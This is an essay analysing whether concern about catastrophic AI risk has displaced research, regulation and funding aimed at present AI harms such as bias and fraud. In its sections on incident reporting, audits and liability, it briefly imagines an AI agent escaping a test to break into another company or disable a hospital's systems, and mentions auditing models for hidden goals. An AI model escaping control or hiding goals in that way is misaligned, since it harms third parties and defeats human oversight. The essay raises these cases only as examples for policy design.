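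The paper describes the links between the fields as fragile, because 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 53 percent in the shuffled networks, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as happens in most sciences. The fields are also less separate in what people write about, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

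In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety and classified 95.4 percent as disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60 percent of safety papers never mentioned ethics research. Only 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, attacked the other field's approach, so the public dispute takes up very little of the academic literature.

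Most of the papers labelled "disengaged" probably didn't need to discuss the other field, though the label suggests a refusal to. A study of how well face recognition works on dark skin, for example, doesn't need to discuss superintelligence. The classification is also rather subjective. A language model scored the papers, and the human checkers at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement is not an independent check.

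Neither study shows that safety research displaced ethics research, which would mean that ethics had fewer researchers, papers or conference places than it would have had if safety had stayed small. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't show that one specialty is taking resources from the other. Separation might reduce competition if the two fields hire people with different training and apply to different funders.

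Publication counts give little sign that research has turned away from present harms. *Mind the Gap!* counted 2,959 papers on ethics only, 2,874 on safety only and 609 on both. Together these made up about 6 percent of everything the 12 conferences published. Most of the other 94 percent was about making AI work better or applying it, and a computer science department that wanted more people to study bias would find many more candidates there than in safety.

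Ethics research has also grown. FAccT, one of the field's two main conferences, published 890 papers from 2020 to 2025, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 942 since the conference began in 2018. This implies about 50 papers in its first two years and an average of almost 150 a year after that. But these totals don't show whether growth slowed after 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent. A fair test would compare the yearly output of ethics and safety research before and after 2023, and track whether individual researchers moved from bias to safety.

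Such a test would also need a better definition of safety. *Mind the Gap!* includes "jailbreaking," "robustness" and "explainability" among its keywords, and its instructions cite a method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety research. Much "safety" work is therefore about products already in use. If that work grew at the expense of ethics research, researchers would have moved from some present harms to others.

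### Why did present harms lose ground in 2025?

The clearest examples of catastrophic risk displacing present harms come from government. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

But the institute also set up a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images, which are present harms. The British government had founded the institute in 2023, when alarm about catastrophe first peaked, and without that alarm there might have been no institute to study bias. The timing of the change also suggests another motive. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign an international declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at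 a summit in Paris. The British government wanted investment and good relations with President Trump, which gave it reasons unrelated to extinction risk to drop the word "bias".

In the United States, efforts to address present harms and catastrophic risk both lost federal support under Trump. On his first day back in office, he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, including its protections against bias and its safety testing requirements. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped references to both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit kept weapons and cybersecurity but put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on threats from foreign AI. Campaigners on catastrophic risk were presumably not behind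 these changes, since they would have wanted to keep "safety" in the institute's name.

The European Union's AI Act appears to give the critics a stronger case. The law classes AI used in hiring, lending, education and policing as high-risk and imposes special duties on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of those duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The law's rules for general-purpose models, which include duties to manage the most serious risks, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

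However, the delay to the high-risk rules has explanations that do not depend on fear of extinction. Companies had asked for delays to both sets of rules, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. It was probably also easier to postpone rules that had not started and would affect thousands of businesses than to withdraw rules that a few model developers were already following.

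Campaigning on catastrophic risk had even less to do with Colorado's delay of its AI discrimination law. The law, passed in 2024, would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. In August 2025 legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, after technology companies, consumer groups and others failed to agree on who should be liable. Campaigners on catastrophic risk were not asking for the delay and gained nothing from it.

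Industry lobbying has also defeated rules on catastrophic risk. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Several large technology companies had opposed the bill. The same month he signed bills against deepfakes. Taken alone, those decisions might suggest that present harms were taking attention from catastrophic risk.

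The warnings may have had a less direct effect, by persuading ministers that bias was a less important problem, so that it was the first thing cut when companies asked for cuts. The British announcement, which contrasts bias with "the most serious risks," is consistent with this, but minutes of the meetings in which officials chose what to cut would be much better evidence.

Voters, at least, still care about AI's local harms. Lennard complained in September 2026 that choosing between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means ignoring data centers and AI weapons. Seven weeks later, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B, a news site, reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Most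 of these voters had presumably heard the warnings about catastrophic AI risk, but the campaigns were mainly about local effects.

### Trading away state laws

A bargain over federal law could do far more to weaken protections against present harms. American states have written many of the country's rules on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. If Congress canceled the states' AI laws to win the companies' support for a law on catastrophic risk, a job applicant in Colorado would lose a specific legal protection. The effort to prevent catastrophe would then have displaced a protection against a present harm, and the connection would be unusually easy to trace.

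A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress raised this possibility when Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The wording matters because a clause that overrides state rules on "AI models" might also override hiring laws, while one limited to state rules on testing advanced models for catastrophic dangers would not.

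Three other proposals were before Congress or in draft by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it would control dangerous models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |
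| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | A regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow | Keeps stronger ones |

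The strictest proposals on catastrophic risk leave state protections in place. The proposal that would weaken them came from a company, Anthropic, and its critics included safety advocates, who considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A strong law on catastrophic risk therefore does not require weakening state laws, and many people who want such a law are not offering to weaken them.

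They may not get to decide, though. None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. A sponsor who needs more votes might accept an override of state laws late in the negotiations. Most of that draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If Congress added an override that applied at once, states could lose their laws that long before those measures replaced them.

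Pressure to override state laws existed long before these bills and didn't depend on warnings of catastrophe. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and criticized Colorado's by name. Supporters of an override usually argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Warnings of catastrophe could still give them something new to offer in return for an override.

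### Rules that could serve both causes

Some rules, such as incident reporting, could help against both present harms and catastrophic risks, depending on how legislators write them. TIME reports that the EU's AI Act and a California law on advanced AI require developers to tell the authorities about only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Those requirements would probably cover an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company, but they might not cover hiring software that rejected several hundred disabled applicants. A regulator would learn something useful from either case.

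Lowering the reporting threshold for all incidents could leave officials with too many trivial reports. It might be better to require urgent notice of the most serious incidents and a simpler quarterly report on patterns of smaller ones. The reports would also have to be sorted properly. According to TIME, one existing database of AI incidents groups together everything from driverless cars to chatbots, which makes trends hard to see. In January, researchers released a tool that uses a language model to classify the news reports behind each entry.

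Audits could serve both causes because they depend on the same legal powers. An inspector testing a model for racial bias and one testing it for hidden goals both need access to the system, protection from retaliation and independence from the company that built it. Their tests would differ, but a law that gave one of them access could easily cover the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few researchers take advantage of this overlap. Among papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. These samples are small and leave out ethics papers on auditing that never mention safety.

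Liability rules are harder to design for both kinds of harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help a hospital if an escaped AI agent disabled its computers. It might do less for a job applicant rejected by software, because the employer chose to use the software, which may have worked as designed. To help both, a liability law would need to cover businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, and Colorado's negotiators got stuck on that point.

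Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalized groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to make a system both private and resistant to attack than to achieve either alone. An auditor who checked only for dangerous capabilities could therefore approve a fix that made the same product less fair. Testing for dangerous capabilities and fairness together would catch this and cost less than using two teams.

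## Has money moved from present harms to catastrophic risk?

Private money for work on catastrophic AI risk has grown several times over since 2024, but there is little sign that it was diverted from work on present harms. Most of the money comes from a few very rich donors whose other main causes are global health and farm animal welfare, and the foundations that fund work on present harms have promised to give more. But nobody appears to have published a study that tracks each funder's grants from year to year, so the evidence consists mostly of announcements, accounts and grant lists.

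### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization.

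Manifund, a website that helps finance charitable projects, lists 13 funders in its 2026 guide, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The guide's estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because they count some dollars twice when one funder gives through another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Without that money, the estimated total still nearly tripled.

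Even one funder's giving in one year can be hard to measure. Manifund puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure. This is apparently because Manifund adds together two funds that don't exactly match Coefficient's category. Coefficient's public database also leaves out some of its biggest recent grants, including the one to Resolution.

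The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is much smaller. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, according to its *Financial Statements*. Nearly all its income came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit. Its grants fell from $372.7 million in 2022 to less than $10 million in 2023, probably because it was moving an older gift into a related endowment in 2022, when it received only $21,898 in donations.

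That gift came from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, two years before the pause letter. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. So the best-known public campaigns can't have won over the field's first big donors, and Buterin's money helped pay for some of those campaigns. The campaigns may have contributed to the later growth, but Coefficient gives other reasons for it, mainly that AI is progressing quickly and that its grantees should be ready to use new donations that may arrive.

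Governments have spent less. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for its American counterpart. Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so not all of the money is public.

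### Who pays for work on present harms

On November 1, 2023, the White House announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest, including work on rights, workers and accountability. Six of them, Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard, later joined a coalition called Humanity AI. According to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025), the coalition's ten members pledged $500 million over five years. The second pledge may include money promised in the first, so adding them together could count some money twice. The other four foundations' absence from Humanity AI doesn't show that they cut their funding.

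Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, security covers everything from driverless cars to automated loan decisions. The $500 million includes both the members' own grants and their contributions to a pooled fund, and the announcement doesn't list how much each member will give. The pledge therefore doesn't show whether Ford or Mozilla, for example, is spending more on AI than before.

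The pooled fund made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, both of which have criticized talk of superhuman AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call for community-led projects, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September.

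Spread evenly over five years, the Humanity AI pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The grant to Resolution alone was 20 times the pooled fund's first round. But these comparisons exaggerate the imbalance, because much of the work on present harms has other funding. A union that negotiates over AI at work relies on its members' dues, and a government agency that prosecutes voice-cloning fraud has a public budget.

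AI companies and their foundations now fund work on both catastrophic risk and present harms. The OpenAI Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year in health, jobs, community programs and what it calls AI resilience. The AI resilience work covers both causes, since it includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

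The foundation has also awarded about $100 million to community groups through its People-First AI Fund. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the first $50 million, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second $50 million, which went to 163 nonprofits. Most of this money is for exploring how to use AI. That might help a small newspaper, an advice center or a theater company, but it is different from protecting people from biased software.

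Anthropic has concentrated more on jobs. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects, out of the $350 million that Anthropic promised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Some of the research will concern workers AI has already displaced, and some will concern much larger disruptions that may never happen.

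In the table, "both" means that the money could serve both causes, though not necessarily equally.

| Funder | Purpose | Cause | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety research, security and training | Catastrophic risk | 2025 | $351 million committed |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | Catastrophic risk | 2026 | More than $1 billion expected |
| Future of Life Institute | Grants to charitable organizations | Mostly catastrophic risk | 2025 | $26.7 million in grants |
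| British government | Taskforce on advanced AI | Mostly catastrophic risk | From 2023 | £100 million announced |
| British institute and partners | Alignment Project | Mostly catastrophic risk | Not stated | More than £27 million pooled |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health, jobs, AI resilience, communities | Both, and other causes | One year | At least $1 billion expected |
| Anthropic | Research on economic effects | Mostly present harms | From 2026 | $200 million pledged |
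| Ten foundations | AI in the public interest | Present harms | From 2023 | More than $200 million pledged |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | Present harms | Five years from 2025 | $500 million pledged |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | First grants | Present harms | 2026 | $8 million awarded |
| OpenAI Foundation | Community groups exploring AI | Mostly neither | 2025–26 | About $100 million awarded |

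### What else could Coefficient have funded?

Coefficient Giving is the best place to look for displacement because its AI safety spending has grown by far the most in dollars. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that its total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, to over $1 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Subtracting its AI safety commitments from those totals gives a rough estimate of its other giving.

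| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $0.17 billion | $0.35 billion | $1 billion |
| Everything else | about $0.5 billion | about $0.65 billion | about $1 billion |
| AI safety's share | about 25% | about 35% | about 50% |

Funding for the other causes roughly doubled, even though their share fell from about three-quarters to half. The last column is especially uncertain because Coefficient may pay out a commitment over several years. In July 2026 it also raised that year's allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programs, to $1 billion. That alone would take up all of "everything else", so the table probably understates the other causes' gains.

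They might have gained even more if Coefficient had not become so worried about AI. Its chief executive writes that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. Any money diverted to AI would mainly have come from other causes that Coefficient supports, such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing. Nothing in Coefficient's priorities suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to victims of biased software.

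Other causes could also lose money later. Moskovitz and Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune, so a dollar they spend on AI safety in 2026 is one they can't give to another cause in 2036. This loss can't be seen in annual budgets, because funding for every cause can grow while the donors are spending faster.

Money goes the other way in one unusual case. Coefficient sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. Manifund reports that Coefficient donates its shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it pays people to study. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

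### Do the two causes share donors?

The main donors hardly overlap. Moskovitz, Tuna and Buterin are not members of Humanity AI, and neither is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on existential risk. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI is on Manifund's list of AI safety funders.

The clearest exception is the Packard Foundation. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, worth $450,000 in total, for meetings at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard paid for the second, $150,000 in 2026, from its program on just societies, democracy and rights. A group that works on bias might have wanted that money. But even if all $450,000 came from work on present harms, the loss would be less than 0.1% of Humanity AI's pledge.

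Funding for work on present harms probably depends more on these foundations' other priorities than on grants for catastrophic risk. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion, and American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. For Ford that would be about $800 million, eight times the yearly average of the whole Humanity AI pledge. If Ford's trustees gave less to AI than critics would like, the reason is more likely to be Ford's inequality programs than Coefficient's grants to safety researchers.

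Some donors who fund work on catastrophic risk also pay for work that may help with present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. Of that, $8 million went through a "Fairness Track." The grantees may not work on biased software, because "fairness" could also mean sharing the benefits of future AI more widely. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) also lists a call from Coefficient for $10 million to $30 million of projects on health and the economy in a world that advanced AI may transform.

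None of these funders has announced that it cut work on present harms to pay for work on catastrophic risk. Foundations seldom explain such decisions, but few funders had large programs on both, so few could have made such a cut.

That is changing as AI companies become major donors. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion has to cover jobs, model safety and medicine, so its staff may have to choose between them. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion.

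Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) makes the pledge subject to stockholder approval and lists help for displaced workers as an example of what the fund might support. Anthropic will keep most of its AI safety research inside the company. If that division lasts, the fund could do more for present harms than for catastrophic risk. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, and a group that wants to sue AI companies over discrimination may not want to depend on one of them for money.

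### Did the warnings bring in money for present harms?

The 2023 pledge is the best candidate for crowding in, where attention to catastrophic risk helps attract money for present harms. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on the day Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. She argued that existing harms could also be existential for the people they hurt, such as an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. The summit mostly discussed catastrophe, but it gave her an audience for announcing money aimed largely at other problems.

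But the occasion on which the ten foundations announced the money may not be why they gave it. Several had funded work on technology and rights for years, and ChatGPT had given them a good reason to spend more even without warnings about extinction. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, as Grunewald noted.

The case for crowding in is weaker still for Humanity AI. In its announcement, the coalition says it formed because of AI's spread into everyday life and questions about jobs and artists' rights. It mentions risks to national security but not extinction. Critics of the warnings about catastrophe also run some of the groups the coalition supports, so donors may have given partly to counter the attention those warnings were getting. That would still be crowding in, because the warnings would have helped prompt the donations.

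Concern about powerful AI may also explain the companies' spending on jobs. Anthropic's leaders have warned about both catastrophe and unemployment, and the same concern may motivate its safety research and its economic research. If so, we would expect spending on the two to grow together even if neither drew money to the other. Anthropic also has an interest in reassuring people who fear losing their jobs.

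### Cuts to public research

Publicly funded research on present harms has lost money for reasons that have little to do with concern about extinction. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, began to cancel grants that no longer matched its priorities, and it ended more than a thousand. It named diversity and misinformation among the subjects it would stop supporting, which made research on biased or deceptive AI an obvious target.

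The Trump administration wanted less research on those subjects, whether or not it involved AI. It also proposed cutting the NSF's whole budget by more than half, so it was probably not trying to free up money for work on catastrophic risk.

An earlier American program ended before the warnings became prominent. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. The third and last round of awards came in early 2022, more than a year before the pause letter, so the letter can't be why the program ended. The letter might still have made a successor less likely.

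Britain increased its funding for work on both present harms and catastrophic risk in 2023. In June, within weeks of the extinction statement, it announced £31 million for a research program on responsible and trustworthy AI. The taskforce on advanced AI received £100 million. A critic could fairly object that the taskforce got about three times as much, but without the alarm about catastrophe, the Treasury might well have kept that money.

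Some public spending on present harms is tiny. In late 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission offered a top prize of $25,000 for ways to protect people from voice cloning. This may be far too little, but campaigning on catastrophic risk diverted money from this work only if someone would otherwise have offered more.

### Fellows, journalists and elections

Funding can also shift attention, and the best-known complaint about this concerns congressional staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. Much of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy grantee that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the fellows would steer lawmakers away from present harms toward speculative catastrophes, and would encourage licensing rules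 that could protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it takes no positions on policy. Its defenders add that Congress badly needs people who understand technology. Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the complaint, because a program that never tells its fellows what to say can still influence Congress by choosing people who already find one danger more urgent.

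A fellow whose salary is paid from outside adds a worker to the office, so a fellow who studies catastrophe need not take time from a colleague who studies fraud. But the senator's time and the committee's calendar are still limited. A good test would compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that requested one but did not get one. If the offices with fellows held fewer hearings on fraud or discrimination, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view.

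Open Philanthropy was one of several outside funders. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object at least as much to these fellows.

Donors also pay for news coverage. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the nonprofit was close to the AI safety movement. Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists cover AI. The $10 million could shift coverage toward catastrophic risk, but it may also pay for stories about fraud and lost jobs that shrinking newspapers would not otherwise have run.

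In elections, the largest sums came from groups that want lighter regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was putting $100 million toward friendly candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) described a second group with the same budget. These were planned amounts, and the groups may have spent more or less by election day.

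By comparison, the Future of Life Institute said in February 2026 that it could spend up to $8 million on a campaign for AI regulation. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) described the campaign's audience as the millions of Americans "already feeling AI's impact," which sounds more like an appeal about present harms than about extinction. If the two industry-friendly groups win, both causes could suffer, since candidates who oppose rules on dangerous models may also oppose rules on hiring software.

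### What would a proper test need?

A proper test would need each funder's annual payments since about 2018, divided into catastrophic risk, present harms, work that serves both, and everything else. Researchers would have to separate pledges from payments and trace money back to the original donor, so that a dollar from Moskovitz that passes through two other funds is counted only once. They would also need to read the grants, since labels such as "safety," "resilience" and "fairness" can cover very different kinds of work.

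Researchers could compare funders that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. Suppose two foundations each spent $10 million on present harms in 2022. One starts a program on catastrophic risk in 2023, and by 2026 its annual spending on present harms has risen to $14 million. The other starts no such program, and its spending rises to $18 million. The first foundation did not cut its spending on present harms, but the comparison suggests that it would have spent $4 million more on them in 2026 without the new program.

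The $4 million estimate could still overstate the total loss. The second foundation may have given more because the first was giving less than its grantees had hoped, in which case some groups that missed out at the first got their money from the second. Researchers could check by asking the groups which renewals they lost, what reasons they were given and who replaced the money.

The health-aid researchers could compare 44 countries, but there may be too few suitable foundations to tell reliably whether money has moved from present harms to catastrophic risk. Packard is one of the few known funders of work on both, and its grants for catastrophic risk are very small. The OpenAI Foundation could eventually provide better evidence if it publishes how much it gives to each cause every year and which proposals it turned down for lack of money.

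## How could one tell whether present harms get too little?

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether present AI harms get too little money and attention. To tell, we would need good estimates of how much harm AI does and how much of it another dollar would prevent, and both are scarce. Evidence about diversion can't replace these estimates, because work on bias could be badly underfunded even if it had lost no funding to work on extinction risk.

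Both causes could also be short of money. Someone can want more help for victims of AI fraud without thinking that anyone spends too much on preventing extinction.

### A DALY for AI

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) let health researchers compare asthma with cancer, and so notice how loosely NIH funding followed disease burden. Harms from AI have no such common unit. AI can deprive people of their savings, jobs, privacy or lives, and there is no agreed way to say how many stolen dollars are as bad as one wrongful arrest.

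The nearest thing to a test may be a five-level severity scale that Saeri, Graham and colleagues gave to a panel of 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows the top three levels for three of those harms.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
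| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Researchers can't add these levels together as they can DALYs, because "severe" covers both a few hundred deaths and nearly a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equally bad.

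The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. It was raised to $100 billion after testing, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change is reasonable, since other work on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion, but the new definition moved some present harms out of the top level and left a loss of $50 billion outside every level.

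A better unit would need weights, as DALYs have for different disabilities. Researchers could ask a large sample of people to choose between pairs of harms, such as losing $40,000 to a scammer or losing a job offer because of biased software. Their answers would vary but would at least make the comparison explicit.

### Fraud, bias and lost jobs

Fraud is the easiest of these harms to count, because victims usually know how much they lost. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related scams separately. It listed 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the report's average for all internet crime. PPC Land put losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, so AI-related scams made up about 4 percent.

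The $893 million includes only complaints that mention AI. A grandmother who never realized that the voice on the phone was a clone would not mention it, and many victims never complain to the FBI. The bureau said the figure could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But some scammers who used AI would have stolen the same money without it, so the losses AI caused may be more or less than $893 million.

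Biased decisions are much harder to count, since few victims know that software treated them unfairly. An expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel wrote that unintentional bias in hiring, insurance and lending was "sure to exceed $2 billion annually." This is an anonymous guess with no calculation behind it, and the same expert added that it would be hard to keep the cost under $20 billion even with sensible safeguards.

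Another expert described a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimated it in certain groups of patients, making them less likely to receive transplants. The expert supposed that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, but asked what the right comparison was. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, abandoning the formula might save few of them. Similarly, an audit can show that a hiring program favors white applicants, but to estimate the harm we also need to know how many employers rely on it and whether their human recruiters were any fairer.

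Even when a job loss is plain, it is often unclear whether AI caused it. In March 2026, 30 percent of Americans feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, but that figure measures worry rather than layoffs. Employers' announcements are not much better evidence. One company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because of poor sales, while another may stop hiring junior translators without announcing it. The harm also depends on what happens next, because a translator who finds equally good work within a month loses far less than one who never does. A useful measure would follow the pay of workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI for several years.

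### What incident databases miss

Databases of AI incidents cover many kinds of harm, but the number of entries is a poor measure of each problem's size when a database is built from news reports, as the OECD's is, because it contains what journalists noticed. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, while a program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants may not get one until somebody sues.

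Counting entries also doesn't show how many people each one affected. One entry might describe a single wrongful arrest and another a fraud ring with 5,000 victims. Most of the 22,364 complaints to the FBI presumably never made the news. A rise in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more reporters are covering it. The databases also miss accidents that companies don't disclose, including near misses that might be evidence about catastrophic risk.

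### Eight billion people and a small probability

Extinction has no past cases to count, so the only way to put it on the same scale is to multiply its probability by the number of people who would die. The table does this for 8 billion people and spreads the expected deaths evenly over ten years.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
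| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 800 |

Most people would call both a 0.1 percent chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance very unlikely, but the first works out to 800,000 expected deaths a year and the second to 800. The lower figure is not far above what the expert on the panel supposed for a single kidney formula, and would make extinction one problem among many. The higher figure would make it a far larger burden than any present AI harm described here.

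We can't tell from existing data which is closer. Forecasts differ widely even for a less complete disaster within a few years. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined in one case as at least 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, a 35-fold difference. The FBI's fraud figure may be wrong by a large factor too, but better reporting would improve it, whereas another year without extinction is very little evidence about a risk of 0.1 percent.

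Expected deaths also differ from actual ones. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, then 999 times out of 1,000 it doesn't happen, and the 800,000 expected deaths a year never appear in mortality statistics. It isn't an arithmetic mistake to prefer helping people being harmed now, or to think extinction would be much worse than 8 billion separate deaths because nobody would be left to recover from it.

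### What the next dollar would do

Even a perfect measure of burden would not settle how to divide the money. *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024), a review of how funders choose health research, describes five questions that a World Health Organization committee proposed in 1996: how big the problem is, why it persists, whether anyone knows enough to start on a remedy, how cost-effective the remedy would be, and how much others are already doing.

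Suppose a $10 million grant to correct biased medical software would save 100 lives. If we count only people now alive, a grant of the same size for preventing extinction would have to reduce the risk by one in 80 million to save as many lives on average. Nobody knows how to check whether a grant reduced the risk by that much, by a tenth as much, or not at all. The grant might also increase the risk if the research it funded helped companies build more powerful models sooner.

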